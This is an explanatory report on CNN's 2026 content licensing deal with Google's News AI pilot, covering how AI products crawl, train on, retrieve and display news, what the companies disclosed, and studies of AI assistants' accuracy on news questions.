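# CNN's generative AI content deal with Google

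## How do AI products use news, and what can a publisher license?

CNN, the American news network, announced a multi-year partnership with Google on 15 October 2026. Google pays for what CNN (2026) calls "enhanced content rights". The deal brought CNN into the News AI pilot, which Google started in December 2025 to pay publishers for content it uses in new AI features in Google News. The features rely on generative AI, software that writes text or produces images and sound on request. More than 400 publications had joined the pilot by the day of CNN's announcement, as BNN Bloomberg reported in *CNN, Axios and other publishers join Google's AI news program* (2026).

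Two early reports, *Google signs AI licensing partnership with CNN* (Keys, 2026) and *AI Is Paying for News, but at What Price?* (Katz, 2026), described the deal as allowing Google to train its AI tools on CNN's journalism. But in the statements Keys quoted, CNN referred to "experimental features in Google products" and payment for the "delivery and use" of its work, and did not mention training. Training is only one way a technology company can use a news article, and a publisher can permit one use while refusing another.

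A licence is permission to do something that the law otherwise reserves to the owner. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) lists five things that American law reserves to a copyright owner: reproducing the work, distributing it, publicly performing it, publicly displaying it, and preparing new works derived from it. "Training" and "retrieval" are names for uses of a work, not for rights on this list. Contracts deal with the two uses separately because they involve different copies at different times and give the reader something different.

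### Crawling, indexing and the link

Suppose CNN reports at nine one morning that the state has closed a highway bridge after inspectors found a cracked girder. The story's page has a photograph and 900 words of text, including quotations from two inspectors.

Google may discover the page through a link from one it already knows, such as CNN's home page, or through a list of addresses that CNN supplies. Its crawler, a program that visits and copies web pages, then downloads the text and the photograph. Google explains in its guide to Search that its systems next analyse the page and may store the results in a large database called the index. When somebody types "bridge closed", the systems look for matches in the index rather than on the live web, so all the copying has happened before the search. The reader sees a headline that links to CNN, often with a snippet (a short extract) beneath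 it, and has to click to read the story.

Publishers have generally let search engines do this without a signed licence because the links bring readers. CNN's word "enhanced" implies rights beyond this arrangement, but neither company has published the exact scope of those rights.

A publisher can ask crawlers to stay away from some or all of its pages by placing a text file named robots.txt at the top level of its site. The file names a crawler and lists the paths it may or may not visit. "Disallow: /" under a crawler's name means that it should stay off the whole site, and rules under an asterisk apply to every crawler the file does not name. CNN could therefore allow a search engine's crawler and disallow one that gathers training data, as long as the two have different names.

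The robots.txt file does not physically block anything. *RFC 9309*, the technical standard for robots.txt by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, describes the file's contents as rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and says they "are not a form of access authorization". A crawler that ignores the file can download the bridge story as easily as a reader's browser can. Operators also choose their crawlers' names, so a program can appear under a name the publisher has never heard of. To keep a program out, the publisher needs a server that refuses the request, for instance by demanding a password. The standard also warns against listing private pages in robots.txt, since anyone can read the file and learn where they are.

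A second limit is that a robots.txt rule governs a crawler's visit but not what the company later does with the copy. One visit can serve several purposes. For example, Google states in its guide for website owners that the generative AI models in Search use crawlable public pages both "to learn patterns" and to ground their answers in sources. A later section covers Google's own crawler controls.

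### Training

To train a large language model, a developer first assembles a dataset that can include millions or billions of web pages, some of which may be news stories. The U.S. Copyright Office describes several rounds of copying in this process. The developer downloads each page, moves it between storage systems, converts its format and may include it in a filtered subset, then copies the finished dataset to fast storage. During training, the computers make further temporary copies as they feed the text to the model in batches.

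The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. A language model typically learns by predicting the next piece of a text. Given "the state has closed the", it assigns a probability to each possible continuation. The training program compares these probabilities with the word the reporter wrote, "bridge", and adjusts the weights to make that word slightly more likely in that context. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model can write fluent sentences on many subjects.

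Training on a news story usually makes tiny changes to a great many of the numbers in a model, called weights, rather than storing the story as a document that anyone could look up. Models do memorise some passages, though, and AI companies and copyright owners dispute how often. In one experiment that the Copyright Office cites, researchers found that a model had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training dataset of more than 200 million documents. The Office reasons that if a model can reproduce a passage that nobody supplied in the request, the passage must exist in some form in the weights, and copying the weights may then amount to copying the work.

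When a model answers from training alone, the reader doesn't see the CNN page or a link to it, and the answer can't cover events after the training data ended, such as a bridge closure. A training licence would cover the copies in the dataset and those made during training. It would also need to specify whether the developer may keep the dataset for future models, a practice the Copyright Office describes as common among major developers. Time limits work poorly for training because deleting the dataset when the licence expires doesn't remove the story's influence from models already trained on it.

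### Retrieval

Suppose a commuter asks an AI product whether a bridge is open. The system searches for relevant pages, finds a CNN story and adds its text to the prompt, the material the model receives before it writes an answer. This process, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), does not change the model's weights.

The U.S. Copyright Office describes two common ways for an AI system to find material for its answers. A developer can copy articles into a database in advance, and the system searches it when a user asks a question. This technique was introduced using Wikipedia articles cut into chunks of 100 words. Or the system can fetch outside pages when the user asks. In the Office's example, a user asks Anthropic's assistant, Claude, which show won the Outstanding Drama award at the 2024 Emmys. Claude writes several search queries, and the system sends them to an outside search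 engine. The system then copies the full text of the top results, including articles from CBS and Billboard, for Claude to use in an answer that may be only one sentence long.

Google uses the first approach in that it draws on an index it has already built. Its ranking systems pick pages from the Search index, and a model uses them to write a response with links to supporting pages. The model may also send out several related queries at once, which Google calls query fan-out. For the commuter, these might include "bridge detour" and "bridge repair date", and each could bring in a different publisher's story.

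The commuter sees an answer in the model's words, usually with links. A retrieval licence would let the developer store the story in a database or fetch it on demand, and give it to a model as source material. An end date has more effect on retrieval than on training, because the developer can remove the story from the database and stop fetching it. Some copies could remain, though, because many chat systems keep a history of each conversation, which can include the retrieved text.

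### Display and delivery

Display concerns what the product presents to the reader, which can be a headline, an extract, the photograph, an AI-written summary or a synthetic voice reading the news. A system might retrieve the entire bridge story and show one sentence of it, so permission to retrieve does not settle how much the product may show. The law treats abridgments and condensations as derivative works, so a summary can involve the right to prepare derivative works as well as the right of reproduction. Showing the text or reading it aloud may also involve the rights of public display and public performance. A display licence could set the length of an extract, allow or exclude the photograph, and require CNN's name and a link.

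A new Google help document lists the Google News features that run on licensed content, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google News GAI Features*: story previews, audio briefings and multimedia article cards. A story preview, also called an article overview, is an AI-written preview of a partner's article. An audio briefing is an AI-generated spoken digest of the day's news. Google states that audio briefings find material either through its normal web crawl or through agreements with selected publishers, so hearing a CNN story in one would not prove that CNN had licensed it.

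Delivery is how the story reaches the product. CNN could send the story through an API, a fixed way for one computer system to request data from another, instead of waiting for a crawler to collect it. The headline, text, time of publication and photo credit would arrive in labelled fields, and CNN could send an update as soon as the state reopened the bridge. A feed can also carry articles behind a login, which a crawler cannot reach. The product stores a copy when the feed delivers it, and the reader cannot tell how it arrived.

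Here the publisher sells access and convenience. A contract that covered only the feed would leave open what the recipient may do with the articles, so the parties also have to name the uses. Press Gazette, a trade publication on the news business, quotes Google as paying publishers for "extended display rights and content delivery methods like APIs". According to MediaPost's *Google Finds Links To Expand News Pilot Beyond 400 Publications* (2026), Google pays for the delivery and use of articles "to develop new AI features". That wording is looser, because developing a feature could mean testing a page layout or adjusting a model's weights.

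### Google's products

The bridge story could turn up in any of five Google products, whose names are easy to mix up.

- Google Search is the general search engine, which lists links from across the web and, for news queries, may add a "Top stories" section and a News tab.
- AI Overviews are AI-written answers, with links, at the top of some Google Search results pages.
- AI Mode is a conversational form of Google Search, in which the reader gets an AI-written answer and can ask follow-up questions.
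- The Gemini app is a separate AI assistant that answers questions, makes images and video, and carries out tasks for its user.
- Google News is a separate app and website for news, and the home of article overviews and audio briefings.

In May 2026 Google connected the first three, so that a reader can go from a question to a results page with an AI Overview and then ask a follow-up in AI Mode (*100 things we announced at I/O 2026*, 2026). According to Pew Research Center, some queries now open an interactive AI interface instead of the usual list of links.

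An article overview in Google News previews one partner's story, while an AI Overview in Google Search can draw on many publishers' pages. The requirements for inclusion also differ. Google does not require a paid licence for a page to appear in Search's AI features, but the page must be indexed and eligible for a snippet, and the site must be included in those features through Search Console, Google's tool for website owners.

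### Facts, expression and fair use

Copyright protects the way the reporter told the bridge story, not the facts in it. Infringement requires copying elements "that are original", a Supreme Court phrase quoted by the U.S. Copyright Office, and a fact does not originate with the person who reports it, however much work it took to find. Any newspaper or AI product may therefore state that the bridge closed because of a cracked girder. Copyright does protect the reporter's sentences and the photograph. A copy with a few words changed is still subject to the owner's rights if it remains substantially similar to the original, so a 300-word summary that follows the article's phrasing and structure might take protected material.

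The distinction helps less with the copies behind the screen. To produce those four words, the system may have copied all 900 words of the article, expression included. Whether it needed permission then depends largely on fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's consent. The statute lists four factors for a court to consider:

1. The purpose and character of the use. A court asks why the copier used the work, whether the use was commercial, and whether it served a new purpose or merely replaced the original.
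2. The nature of the work. Courts generally allow more copying from a factual work, such as a news report, than from a novel.
3. The amount. This covers both how much of the work the copier took and how important that part was.
4. The effect on the market. A court considers whether the use harms the sales or value of the original, which can include the fees that its owner might have earned from licences.

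Judges weigh these factors together, case by case, and can consider others. The party that copied must prove that its use was fair. Because the first factor concerns the particular use, a court could excuse copying the bridge story into a training dataset and still rule against a company whose product displays a long summary of it. A licence removes that uncertainty only for the uses it specifies.

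## What did CNN and Google agree to?

Almost everything public about the agreement comes from a short CNN press release and a short Google blog post about the whole News AI pilot, both published on 15 October 2026. The contract is private, so reporters had to interpret a few loosely worded sentences, and they disagreed about whether Google may train AI models on CNN's journalism.

### CNN's press release

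CNN announced a "strategic multi-year partnership" with Google but gave no end date. It described an agreement under which it supplies rights and receives payment, so "licence" is a more exact word than "partnership", which in law usually means a business whose owners share its profits and debts.

CNN agreed to provide "enhanced content rights". "Enhanced" implies an earlier set of rights, which CNN did not identify. These could be ordinary indexing and linking rights, or rights under an older contract. When the pilot began, Press Gazette reported that Google described it as building on existing commercial partnerships. Most of those fell under Google News Showcase, a scheme launched in 2020 in which Google pays to feature publishers' work in Google News. CNN did not say whether it already had a Showcase contract.

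"Content" is just as broad. BNN Bloomberg notes that CNN's business includes television, streaming, digital news and a consumer subscription service, but the announcement does not specify which of these the rights cover. The rights may not cover everything on a CNN web page, because news sites often carry photographs and reports from outside agencies, and CNN can pass on rights to that material only if its contracts allow it.

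CNN wrote that the rights would enable "experimental features in Google products". *CNN y Google firman una alianza para probar la IA generativa* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE carried by ABC Color, instead describes an agreement to build generative AI into CNN's own news platforms. A remark in CNN's release that Google's tools "will help us explore new ways to discover and engage audiences" may have suggested this reading, but CNN did not announce an AI feature for its own site or app.

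The word "experimental" suggests that Google may still change or drop the features. CNN said they are meant to help explore how generative AI "can further drive engaged audiences" across its journalism, but it made no promise about the number of readers or visits.

Sam Felix, CNN's senior vice president for strategic partnerships and business development, made the remark about Google's tools. According to CNN (2025), Felix joined the network in February 2025 to develop its partnerships with technology platforms and coordinate strategy for its AI projects. In the Google release, Felix spoke of "unlocking new pathways for audiences" to reach CNN's work while CNN receives compensation for the "delivery and use" of its intellectual property "in connection with AI products".

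CNN has given no other description of what Google is paying for. "Delivery" presumably means a data feed or something similar. "Use" could mean almost anything Google does with the stories afterwards. The phrase about AI products narrows it very little, since it fits training, retrieval and display equally well. Felix did not explain how the payment divides between delivery and use, or whether it rises when Google uses more.

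### The claim about safeguarding

CNN also said that the agreement fits an AI strategy that "ensures the safeguarding of its intellectual property" and that the company is in discussions with "responsible industry players". Sicurella (2026) quoted both statements in *CNN signs AI partnership with Google to license its content*, a report for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

A licence can protect a publisher's work because the technology company has to ask first and pay, and the publisher can enforce the terms. Suing companies that neither ask nor pay, as CNN did with Perplexity in May 2026, is consistent with the same strategy. But CNN did not name any safeguards in the Google contract, such as a maximum length for summaries, a ban on training, a right to inspect how Google uses its stories, or a duty to delete copies when the contract ends. Without such details, an outsider cannot judge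 how well the agreement protects CNN's work.

Google told reporters that the pilot's AI features would carry clear attribution and direct links. These are the only protections either company has made public, and they cover every participating publisher. Neither company has said whether CNN's contract makes them binding.

### Google's statement of the same day

Google's *400 publications are now partnering with us* (2026) covers the whole programme and lists CNN as one of the new participants. *Google ニュース「News AI pilot program」世界400以上のメディアに拡大* (石井, 2026), a fuller summary on the Japanese technology site Jetstream, lists others, including Axios, the Financial Times, Forbes and smaller American outlets such as the Post and Courier and Oil City News.

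CNN and Google used very similar language. According to MediaPost, Google also said it was paying for the "delivery and use" of publishers' content. BNN Bloomberg's report applies the phrase "enhanced content rights" to the pilot's publishers in general, not just to CNN. Google's *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*, which announced the pilot's launch in December 2025, gives its aim as exploring how AI "can help drive more engaged audiences", and CNN's release repeats this almost word for word. CNN's phrases may well be the pilot's standard description, in which case they are little evidence of what CNN negotiated for itself.

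The announcements differ about where the work will appear. Google is testing the pilot's article overviews and audio briefings in Google News, while CNN referred only to "Google products". Sicurella concluded that it was unclear which products would use CNN's content. Google News is the most likely, because the pilot's known features are there, but it may not be the only one. According to PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* (2026), which cites the technology news site The Information, the pilot's article overviews also appear in Google's Gemini chatbot.

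The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* describes a separate test in which Google pays publishers based on how much their content contributes to AI-written answers in search and other products. No public evidence shows that CNN is part of that test, so its agreement should not be taken as payment for appearing in AI Overviews.

### What the companies have not disclosed

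*CNN Strikes Multiyear AI Content Deal With Google* (Katz, 2026) reported on the day of the announcement that CNN had not disclosed the financial terms, which Google products are involved or whether the agreement includes training rights. Several other terms that matter in a content licence are also unknown.

- The price. Neither company has published a total, or explained whether Google pays a fixed fee, an amount that depends on use, or both.
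- The length. "Multi-year" could mean two years or ten. A short contract would let CNN renegotiate soon if the features became popular, while a long one would give it steadier income.
- Exclusivity. Google has agreements with hundreds of other publications, and CNN referred to "multiple commercial partnerships" of its own, so neither side has given up dealing with others altogether. The contract could still reserve something narrower for Google, such as a particular kind of feature or early access to some material.
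- Video and archives. CNN has broadcast since 1980 and owns a great deal of footage. A licence for new web articles would be much smaller than one that also included video, transcripts and decades of old reports.
- New products. Google may or may not need CNN's consent to move its stories from an experiment in Google News to another service, including one that does not exist yet.
- Conditions on CNN. In July 2026, Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, noted reports that Google had threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot deals if they opted out of AI Overviews. Whether CNN accepted a condition like this is not known.
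- Termination. The contract presumably sets out when either company can leave early. It may also require Google to delete stored articles at the end.
- Past claims. Licensing contracts sometimes include a release, a promise not to sue over earlier conduct. If CNN gave one, it may have surrendered any claim over Google's previous use of its articles in AI products. If it did not, it could accept Google's payments and still bring such a claim later.

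The last of these could be worth a lot to Google even if it never launched a successful feature using CNN's work, so the public cannot assume that the whole payment is for future use.

### Does the deal include training?

Keys claimed in The Desk that the deal allows training, based on the nature of the pilot, which Keys described as paying large publishers for "the privilege of training artificial intelligence tools on their content". The article links to Google's December 2025 post in support. But Google wrote in that post that its commercial partnerships pay for display rights and methods of delivering content, and that the pilot would experiment with features in Google News. None of that requires training, so the post is poor evidence for Keys's description.

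The summary line on Katz's 19 October column in TheWrap seems to confirm the claim, since it describes CNN as accepting payment from Google to let AI "train on its content". But the column itself opens by describing CNN getting paid when Google uses more of its reporting in AI products, and publishers being compensated for "expanded content rights". Four days earlier, Katz had reported that CNN did not say whether training was included. A one-line summary is weak evidence that anything had changed in those four days.

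A June 2026 report in The Information gives a better reason to suspect that the contract covers training. Citing one unnamed source, it reported that Google was asking publishers in the pilot for broad rights over their content. According to PYMNTS's account of the report, those rights could include training Google's models. Publishers that declined to join would eventually lose the annual fee they received for having articles featured in Google News, because Google planned to end that older programme. MediaPost's *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (2026) also described the wider permissions as including training, but it appears to have been covering the same report, so it is not independent confirmation.

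A Google spokesperson said the company had been "expanding our partnerships" through the pilot to explore how AI could drive more engaged audiences. In the quoted reply, the spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied that Google was asking for training rights.

CNN joined the pilot less than four months later. If Google made the same request of CNN, and CNN agreed, then the deal allows training. But Google could have changed its terms between June and October, and a network as large as CNN may be able to refuse a clause that a local newspaper would have to accept. The June report also concerned rights that Google wanted, and Google could hold the right to train on a publisher's work without using it.

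The opposite reading is that CNN licensed its work for features but not for training. This is an inference from what CNN chose to mention in its release, which focuses on features and audiences finding its journalism. Nothing CNN describes requires a training licence, because Google could build an article overview by retrieval alone.

The contract may still cover training even though the press release doesn't mention it. Felix's "use" is broad enough to include it, as is Google's wording about developing new AI features. If CNN had withheld training rights, it would have had an obvious reason to say so, because it was suing an AI company at the time and wanted to show that it was protecting its work. Its silence is slight evidence that the deal includes training, though a confidentiality clause would explain it equally well.

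So the contract may allow training, but reports that state this as fact don't have enough evidence. Neither company appears to have clarified the point since October. CNN's release gave no launch date for a feature using its licensed work, and a launch would not show whether the contract allows training, because Google can produce overviews and audio briefings with or without a model trained on CNN's stories.

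Google already trains the models in Search on crawlable public pages, so its models may have learned from CNN even if the contract does not mention training. It is uncertain whether CNN has now given permission for training and is being paid for it.

### CNN's new owner

The agreement was CNN's first partnership since Paramount Skydance completed its purchase of the network's previous parent company, Warner Bros. Discovery, according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported the closing of that purchase in the same month as the Google announcement. David Ellison, chief executive of the combined company, wants to present it as a technology-driven media business, and a deal with Google fits that aim.

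The timing alone does not show that Ellison prompted the deal. CNN had hired Felix to pursue technology partnerships about twenty months earlier, under its previous owner. By late 2025, as Sicurella notes, it had also agreed to let Meta use its reporting in an AI chatbot, so CNN was already licensing news to AI companies before the sale.

Google announced CNN alongside publishers with different owners, including Axios, which belongs to Cox Enterprises, so the date more likely reflects the growth of Google's programme than CNN's change of ownership. The new owner may have approved the contract or influenced its final terms, but neither company has said when negotiations began or who at Paramount Skydance took part.

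## What do Google's AI news features do, and how accurate are they?

Google uses partners' journalism in three AI features in Google News: article overviews, audio briefings and multimedia article cards. CNN has not said which features will carry its stories, so these descriptions apply to partners in general. Nobody appears to have published a test of the three features' accuracy. The closest evidence comes from studies of AI assistants, which have the harder task of answering open questions about the news, while an article overview condenses one story that the system already has.

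### From News Showcase to the News AI pilot

The pilot builds on the older News Showcase, which Google describes as a way for publishers to share "their expertise and editorial voice". Editors at a participating newspaper pick stories and arrange them in a panel, a box with the newspaper's branding and links to its site. Google developed Showcase with a first group of publishers that included A Gazeta, a regional publication in Brazil. Publishers can allow or block the panels country by country, according to a later Google help page.

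In Showcase, the publisher's editors decide how to present a story, but in an article overview, Google's AI model writes the text that the reader sees first. A mistake in a Showcase panel is therefore probably the newspaper's, while a mistake in an overview may come from Google's model even though the newspaper's name is on the page.

Bloomberg's *Google in Licensing Talks With News Groups, Following AI Rivals* (2025) made plans for the pilot public in July 2025. A person at one of the outlets Google had approached told Bloomberg that the company wanted to begin with about 20 national news organisations. Google said only that it was "exploring and experimenting" with new kinds of partnership.

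The pilot began on 10 December 2025. Google named nine partners and said there were others. The nine were The Guardian in Britain, The Washington Post and the Washington Examiner in the United States, Der Spiegel in Germany, El País in Spain, Folha de S. Paulo in Brazil, Kompas in Indonesia, The Times of India, and Infobae, a Spanish-language news site that started in Argentina. Most are large national titles, as Bloomberg's source had predicted.

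When CNN joined ten months later, the pilot included more than 400 publications, both small local newsrooms and national ones. If Google did start with about 20, the pilot had grown roughly twentyfold. But one company can own dozens of publications, so Google may have signed far fewer than 400 contracts. The pilot is also still small compared with Google's other media partnerships. When the pilot launched, Google said its commercial partnerships in recent years had covered more than 3,000 publications, platforms and content providers in over 50 countries.

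Google reportedly plans to end the annual Showcase fees, but its newer help document, "About Google News GAI features and publisher partnerships" (GAI means generative AI), still refers to the scheme. According to Schwartz's summary of the document, Google gets the licensed journalism for its AI features through programmes such as the pilot and Showcase. A newspaper with only a Showcase contract might therefore also be supplying material for AI features, depending on the contract's terms.

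### News feeds for the Gemini app

When it launched the pilot, Google also described partnerships with the Brazilian newspaper Estadão and three news agencies: The Associated Press (AP), Indonesia's Antara and South Korea's Yonhap. All four supply real-time information for the Gemini app. The agencies' main business is selling reports to other organisations, so Google is another customer for them.

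Feeds like these help Gemini answer questions about events too recent for its training data. If AP reported a bridge closure at 10:00, Gemini could retrieve the report for a commuter who asked at 10:05, although Google has not published the technical details of how this works.

Google announced the AP arrangement earlier, in *Working with The Associated Press to provide fresh results*, where AP welcomed Google's recognition of its journalism "in the development of its generative AI products". Like CNN's wording, the phrase does not specify whether the agreement covers training as well as retrieval.

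Google has not listed CNN among the organisations that supply real-time news to Gemini. If Gemini cites a CNN story, it may have found the story on the open web, so the citation would not prove that CNN's October deal covers the Gemini app.

### Article overviews

Google now automatically generates a Google News page for each publication, with that outlet's stories on it. Partners' pages have article overviews at the top, which Schwartz says appear on the desktop web version. TechCrunch reported at the launch, in *Google is testing AI-powered article overviews on select publications’ Google News pages*, that the overviews would not appear anywhere else in Google News or in Search.

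The Gemini app may be an exception, if PYMNTS's June 2026 account of the pilot is right. Google could have extended the features to the app between December and June, or the report could have confused two products. The help document covers only Google News, so it doesn't show which is true.

The partner supplies the article, and the model writes a structured overview with key takeaways. For the bridge story, the takeaways might be that the state closed the bridge this morning, inspectors found a cracked girder, and engineers have set no date for reopening. Google selects popular articles for these overviews, so most of an outlet's articles may never get one.

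Schwartz also reports that partners share "enhanced or original content" for the features. Neither Google nor CNN has defined "enhanced." It might mean the full text of paywalled articles or a direct feed, though an ordinary public article would be enough for a short summary.

Search Engine Roundtable's *Google News AI-Powered Article Overviews Go Live For Some Publishers* (2025) described an early version of the overviews. Glenn Gabe, who follows changes to Google's search products, found them on The Washington Post's page within two days of the launch. A notice at the top, under the label "Story previews", told readers that AI had been used. The preview appeared below the notice, with a prominent link to the article.

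Everything on The Washington Post's page in Google News comes from the Post, so the source is easy to identify. It is harder to identify in the AI summaries in Discover, the news feed in Google's search app. Since July 2025, according to TechCrunch, Discover has shown some readers the logos of several publishers above a single summary that cites all of them. A reader who wants to know which newsroom uncovered a particular fact has to work it out from the citations.

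Google says the overviews are meant to give people "more context before they click through". A preview can also satisfy readers enough that they don't click, which matters a great deal for publishers' traffic.

### Audio briefings

In places where Google offers audio briefings, they have their own tab in the Google News app. Google had used synthetic speech for news before. According to an older Google help page, people in the United States could tell Google Assistant, the company's voice assistant, to "play news about bitcoin" and hear snippets of articles. That software read journalists' words aloud, whereas a model writes new text for the briefings in a conversational style and can introduce errors.

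Since August 2026, the app's Android users have been able to choose the topics of their briefing. Google announced the change in *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News* (Loew, 2026) and promised "deeper dives into key stories", which it attributed to the number of publishers in the pilot.

The briefing seems to use partners' articles mainly for its longer items. Google can also use stories from its ordinary web crawl, but Schwartz describes the longer treatments as "partner-powered". This division makes legal sense because a licence is more useful when the system draws heavily on one newsroom's article. A one-line mention of the bridge closure needs only the fact, while a two-minute account of how the inspectors found the crack and what they said about it has to take much more from the article.

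Google is less clear about which articles its briefings link to. Loew wrote that briefings have clear attribution and links to full articles, and did not limit this to partners. In Schwartz's summary, links to cited articles appear when the selected stories come from participating outlets. Schwartz may have described a narrower case, or briefings may use stories from publishers outside the programmes without linking to them.

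A link in the app is also of little use to people who are driving or washing up. They need to hear the attribution, and Google has not specified whether the voice names the outlet each time or the name appears only on the screen. If the voice never says "CNN", a listener could follow a story for several minutes without knowing who reported it.

It is also not known how clearly the app tells people that the speech is synthetic. Google's blog has an audio version of Loew's post with the notice "This content is generated by Google AI. Generative AI is experimental". A similar notice in Google News would appear on the screen, where a listener might not look.

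### Multimedia article cards

The third feature, the multimedia article card, appears in the "For You" feed of the Google News app, which lists stories that Google selects for each user. Each card presents one story with its main points, pictures, AI-generated infographics, and the publisher's branding and links. A card for the bridge story might show CNN's photograph of the girder, a line or two about the closure, and a small diagram of the detour.

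Unlike an article overview, the card appears to readers who did not choose the outlet, so the branding may be their only way to tell whose story it is. The branding could also confuse them, because a CNN photographer's picture and a diagram generated by Google's model would appear on the same card under CNN's logo. A reader could reasonably assume that CNN had checked the diagram. Google's description, as Schwartz relays it, mentions no separate label for the generated graphics.

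Infographics can also go wrong in their own ways, because a chart has to plot each value at a specific point, while a written summary can be vague about a number. If an article gives the number of damaged bridges for only some years, the software has to leave gaps for the others, since any values it added would be made up.

CNN's large stock of photographs and video would suit these cards, if the deal covers it.

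### The EBU and BBC study of AI assistants

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published one of the largest studies of how AI assistants handle news. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity and Google's Gemini. The testers used the free versions because most people use those. Twenty-two public media organisations in 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages.

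Each organisation asked every assistant the same 30 questions in late May and early June 2025. The questions came from real audiences and included "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Before each question, the testers asked the assistant to use their organisation's reporting where possible.

Journalists at the organisations then graded 2,709 answers. They checked whether the facts and quotations were right, whether the cited sources supported the claims, and whether the answer separated opinion from fact. They also looked for slanted wording absent from the source and for missing context that would mislead a non-expert reader. They rated each point as having no issues, some issues or significant issues.

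In results announced by the EBU (2025), 45 per cent of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81 per cent had an issue of some kind. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31 per cent of answers, followed by accuracy at 20 per cent and context at 14 per cent. The accuracy problems included invented details and outdated information.

Gemini did much worse than the other assistants. The table shows the share of each assistant's answers that had significant issues. The last column is the difference between the other two, or the share of answers whose significant issues did not involve sourcing.

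| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Other significant issues only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 4% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 22% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 12% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 15% |

Nearly all of Gemini's bad answers had a sourcing problem, such as citing no source or citing one that did not support what the answer said. The headline figure of 76 per cent therefore mostly measures how well Gemini cited its sources in mid-2025. However, an answer with a bad link could also contain a false statement, so the 4 per cent in the last column does not mean that Gemini was otherwise accurate.

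In one of the EBU's examples, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini based much of its answer on a comic radio segment and presented the jokes as information from Radio France. It also altered the wording of a quotation from the segment. The link that should have led to Radio France went to a video from The Telegraph, a British newspaper, and the video contained none of the information in the answer.

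The assistants rarely declined to answer. Out of 3,113 questions, including extra ones that organisations added about local and national issues, they refused 17.

Performance varied widely by question. The journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 48 per cent of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, 47 per cent of those about the Myanmar death toll, and 9 per cent of those about how many countries were hosting the 2026 football World Cup. The assistants had most difficulty with fast-changing stories, complicated sequences of events and questions that mixed fact with opinion, and much of CNN's output is news of this kind.

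The share of BBC-graded answers with significant issues fell from 51 per cent in an earlier round of the test, which the BBC published in February 2025, to 37 per cent in the second round. For Gemini, the share in the BBC's second round was about half, compared with 76 per cent across all the organisations. Gemini may have handled the BBC's material better than other organisations' material, or English better than other languages, or the BBC's journalists may have graded less strictly than those elsewhere.

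The graders also had a stake in the outcome, because their employers want more control over how AI companies use their work. The EBU called for that control in the same report. This doesn't make the grades wrong, and whether a link leads to the right article is a matter of fact. But distinguishing "some issues" from a "significant issue" takes judgement, and journalists may be stricter about the treatment of their own work than ordinary readers would be. Asking the assistants to use one organisation's sources may also have caused more sourcing errors than everyday use would.

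A bigger reason for caution is that the study's answers are a year and a half old, and AI models have improved quickly since then. This makes the study weak evidence of Gemini's error rate today, though it is still good evidence of what free assistants did in mid-2025.

### Newer tests

The EBU and its members wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. A second international round does not appear to have come out by early December 2026, so how much Gemini has improved on the same questions can't be measured directly.

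Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reported on an experiment by NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines, and the chatbots were more likely to challenge the false claims. For example, the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv. Russia had shelled the monastery in June, and accounts aligned with the Kremlin then blamed Ukraine.

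These results are encouraging for AI products and qualify the 2025 findings, since the alternative to an AI answer is often a page of search results that can also mislead. But the test measured only whether a system rejects a false premise. A chatbot could pass by saying that Russia shelled the monastery and still credit the wrong newspaper with the report, or link to a page that doesn't mention the shelling. The test therefore provides little evidence about the attribution problem that accounted for most of Gemini's failures in the EBU study.

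Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun a series of reports on chatbot reliability called the Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark. As the title of the first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, suggests, a chatbot can give a wrong answer one day and a right one the next, so a single round of questions tests each system only at that moment.

### Why one supplied article is easier

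An assistant that answers an open question can make many mistakes before it starts writing. If a commuter asks whether the bridge is open, the system has to identify which bridge they mean, choose useful search terms and find pages about it. Some of those pages may be a year old and describe an earlier closure, while others may disagree about the cause. The model then has to choose which pages to rely on, combine their information in one answer and cite the source of each claim.

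An article overview skips almost all of this. Google selects the CNN story in advance and gives the model its text, so the model only has to summarize the most important points of a 900-word story. It doesn't need to assess whether CNN is a serious source, and it has no second article to mix up with the first. The software can also omit the overview when an article is unsuitable because it is satire or mainly video, whereas the assistants in the EBU study almost always gave an answer.

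Attribution is easier still in an article overview, because the source article is already identified. The software can copy the publisher's name and the page address from the article's record without using the model. Google has not described how it produces the links, but it would have little reason to do it another way. An assistant that attaches sources to a finished answer, by contrast, can attach the wrong ones, as Gemini did with the Telegraph video. Overviews should therefore rarely link to the wrong page, and Gemini's 72 per cent for sourcing is a poor guide to how often they would.

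The other errors in the EBU study can still occur in a summary of a single article. Suppose an inspector told CNN that the crack "may have been there for years". An overview could turn this into "the crack had been there for years", which removes both the doubt and the speaker. It could reword a quotation and attribute to the inspector words that nobody said, as happened with Radio France's segment. It could also leave out the paragraph where the state disputes the inspector's account. None of these mistakes comes from a bad search, and a correct link beside the text would not prevent them.

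Overviews can also become outdated when a story changes quickly. CNN may publish the bridge story at nine and rewrite it at noon, when engineers reopen one lane. An overview that the model wrote at ten would then be wrong, even though it was accurate at the time. Google could address this by generating a new overview whenever the article changes, and a direct feed from CNN would help. Google has not said how soon it updates its overviews after a correction.

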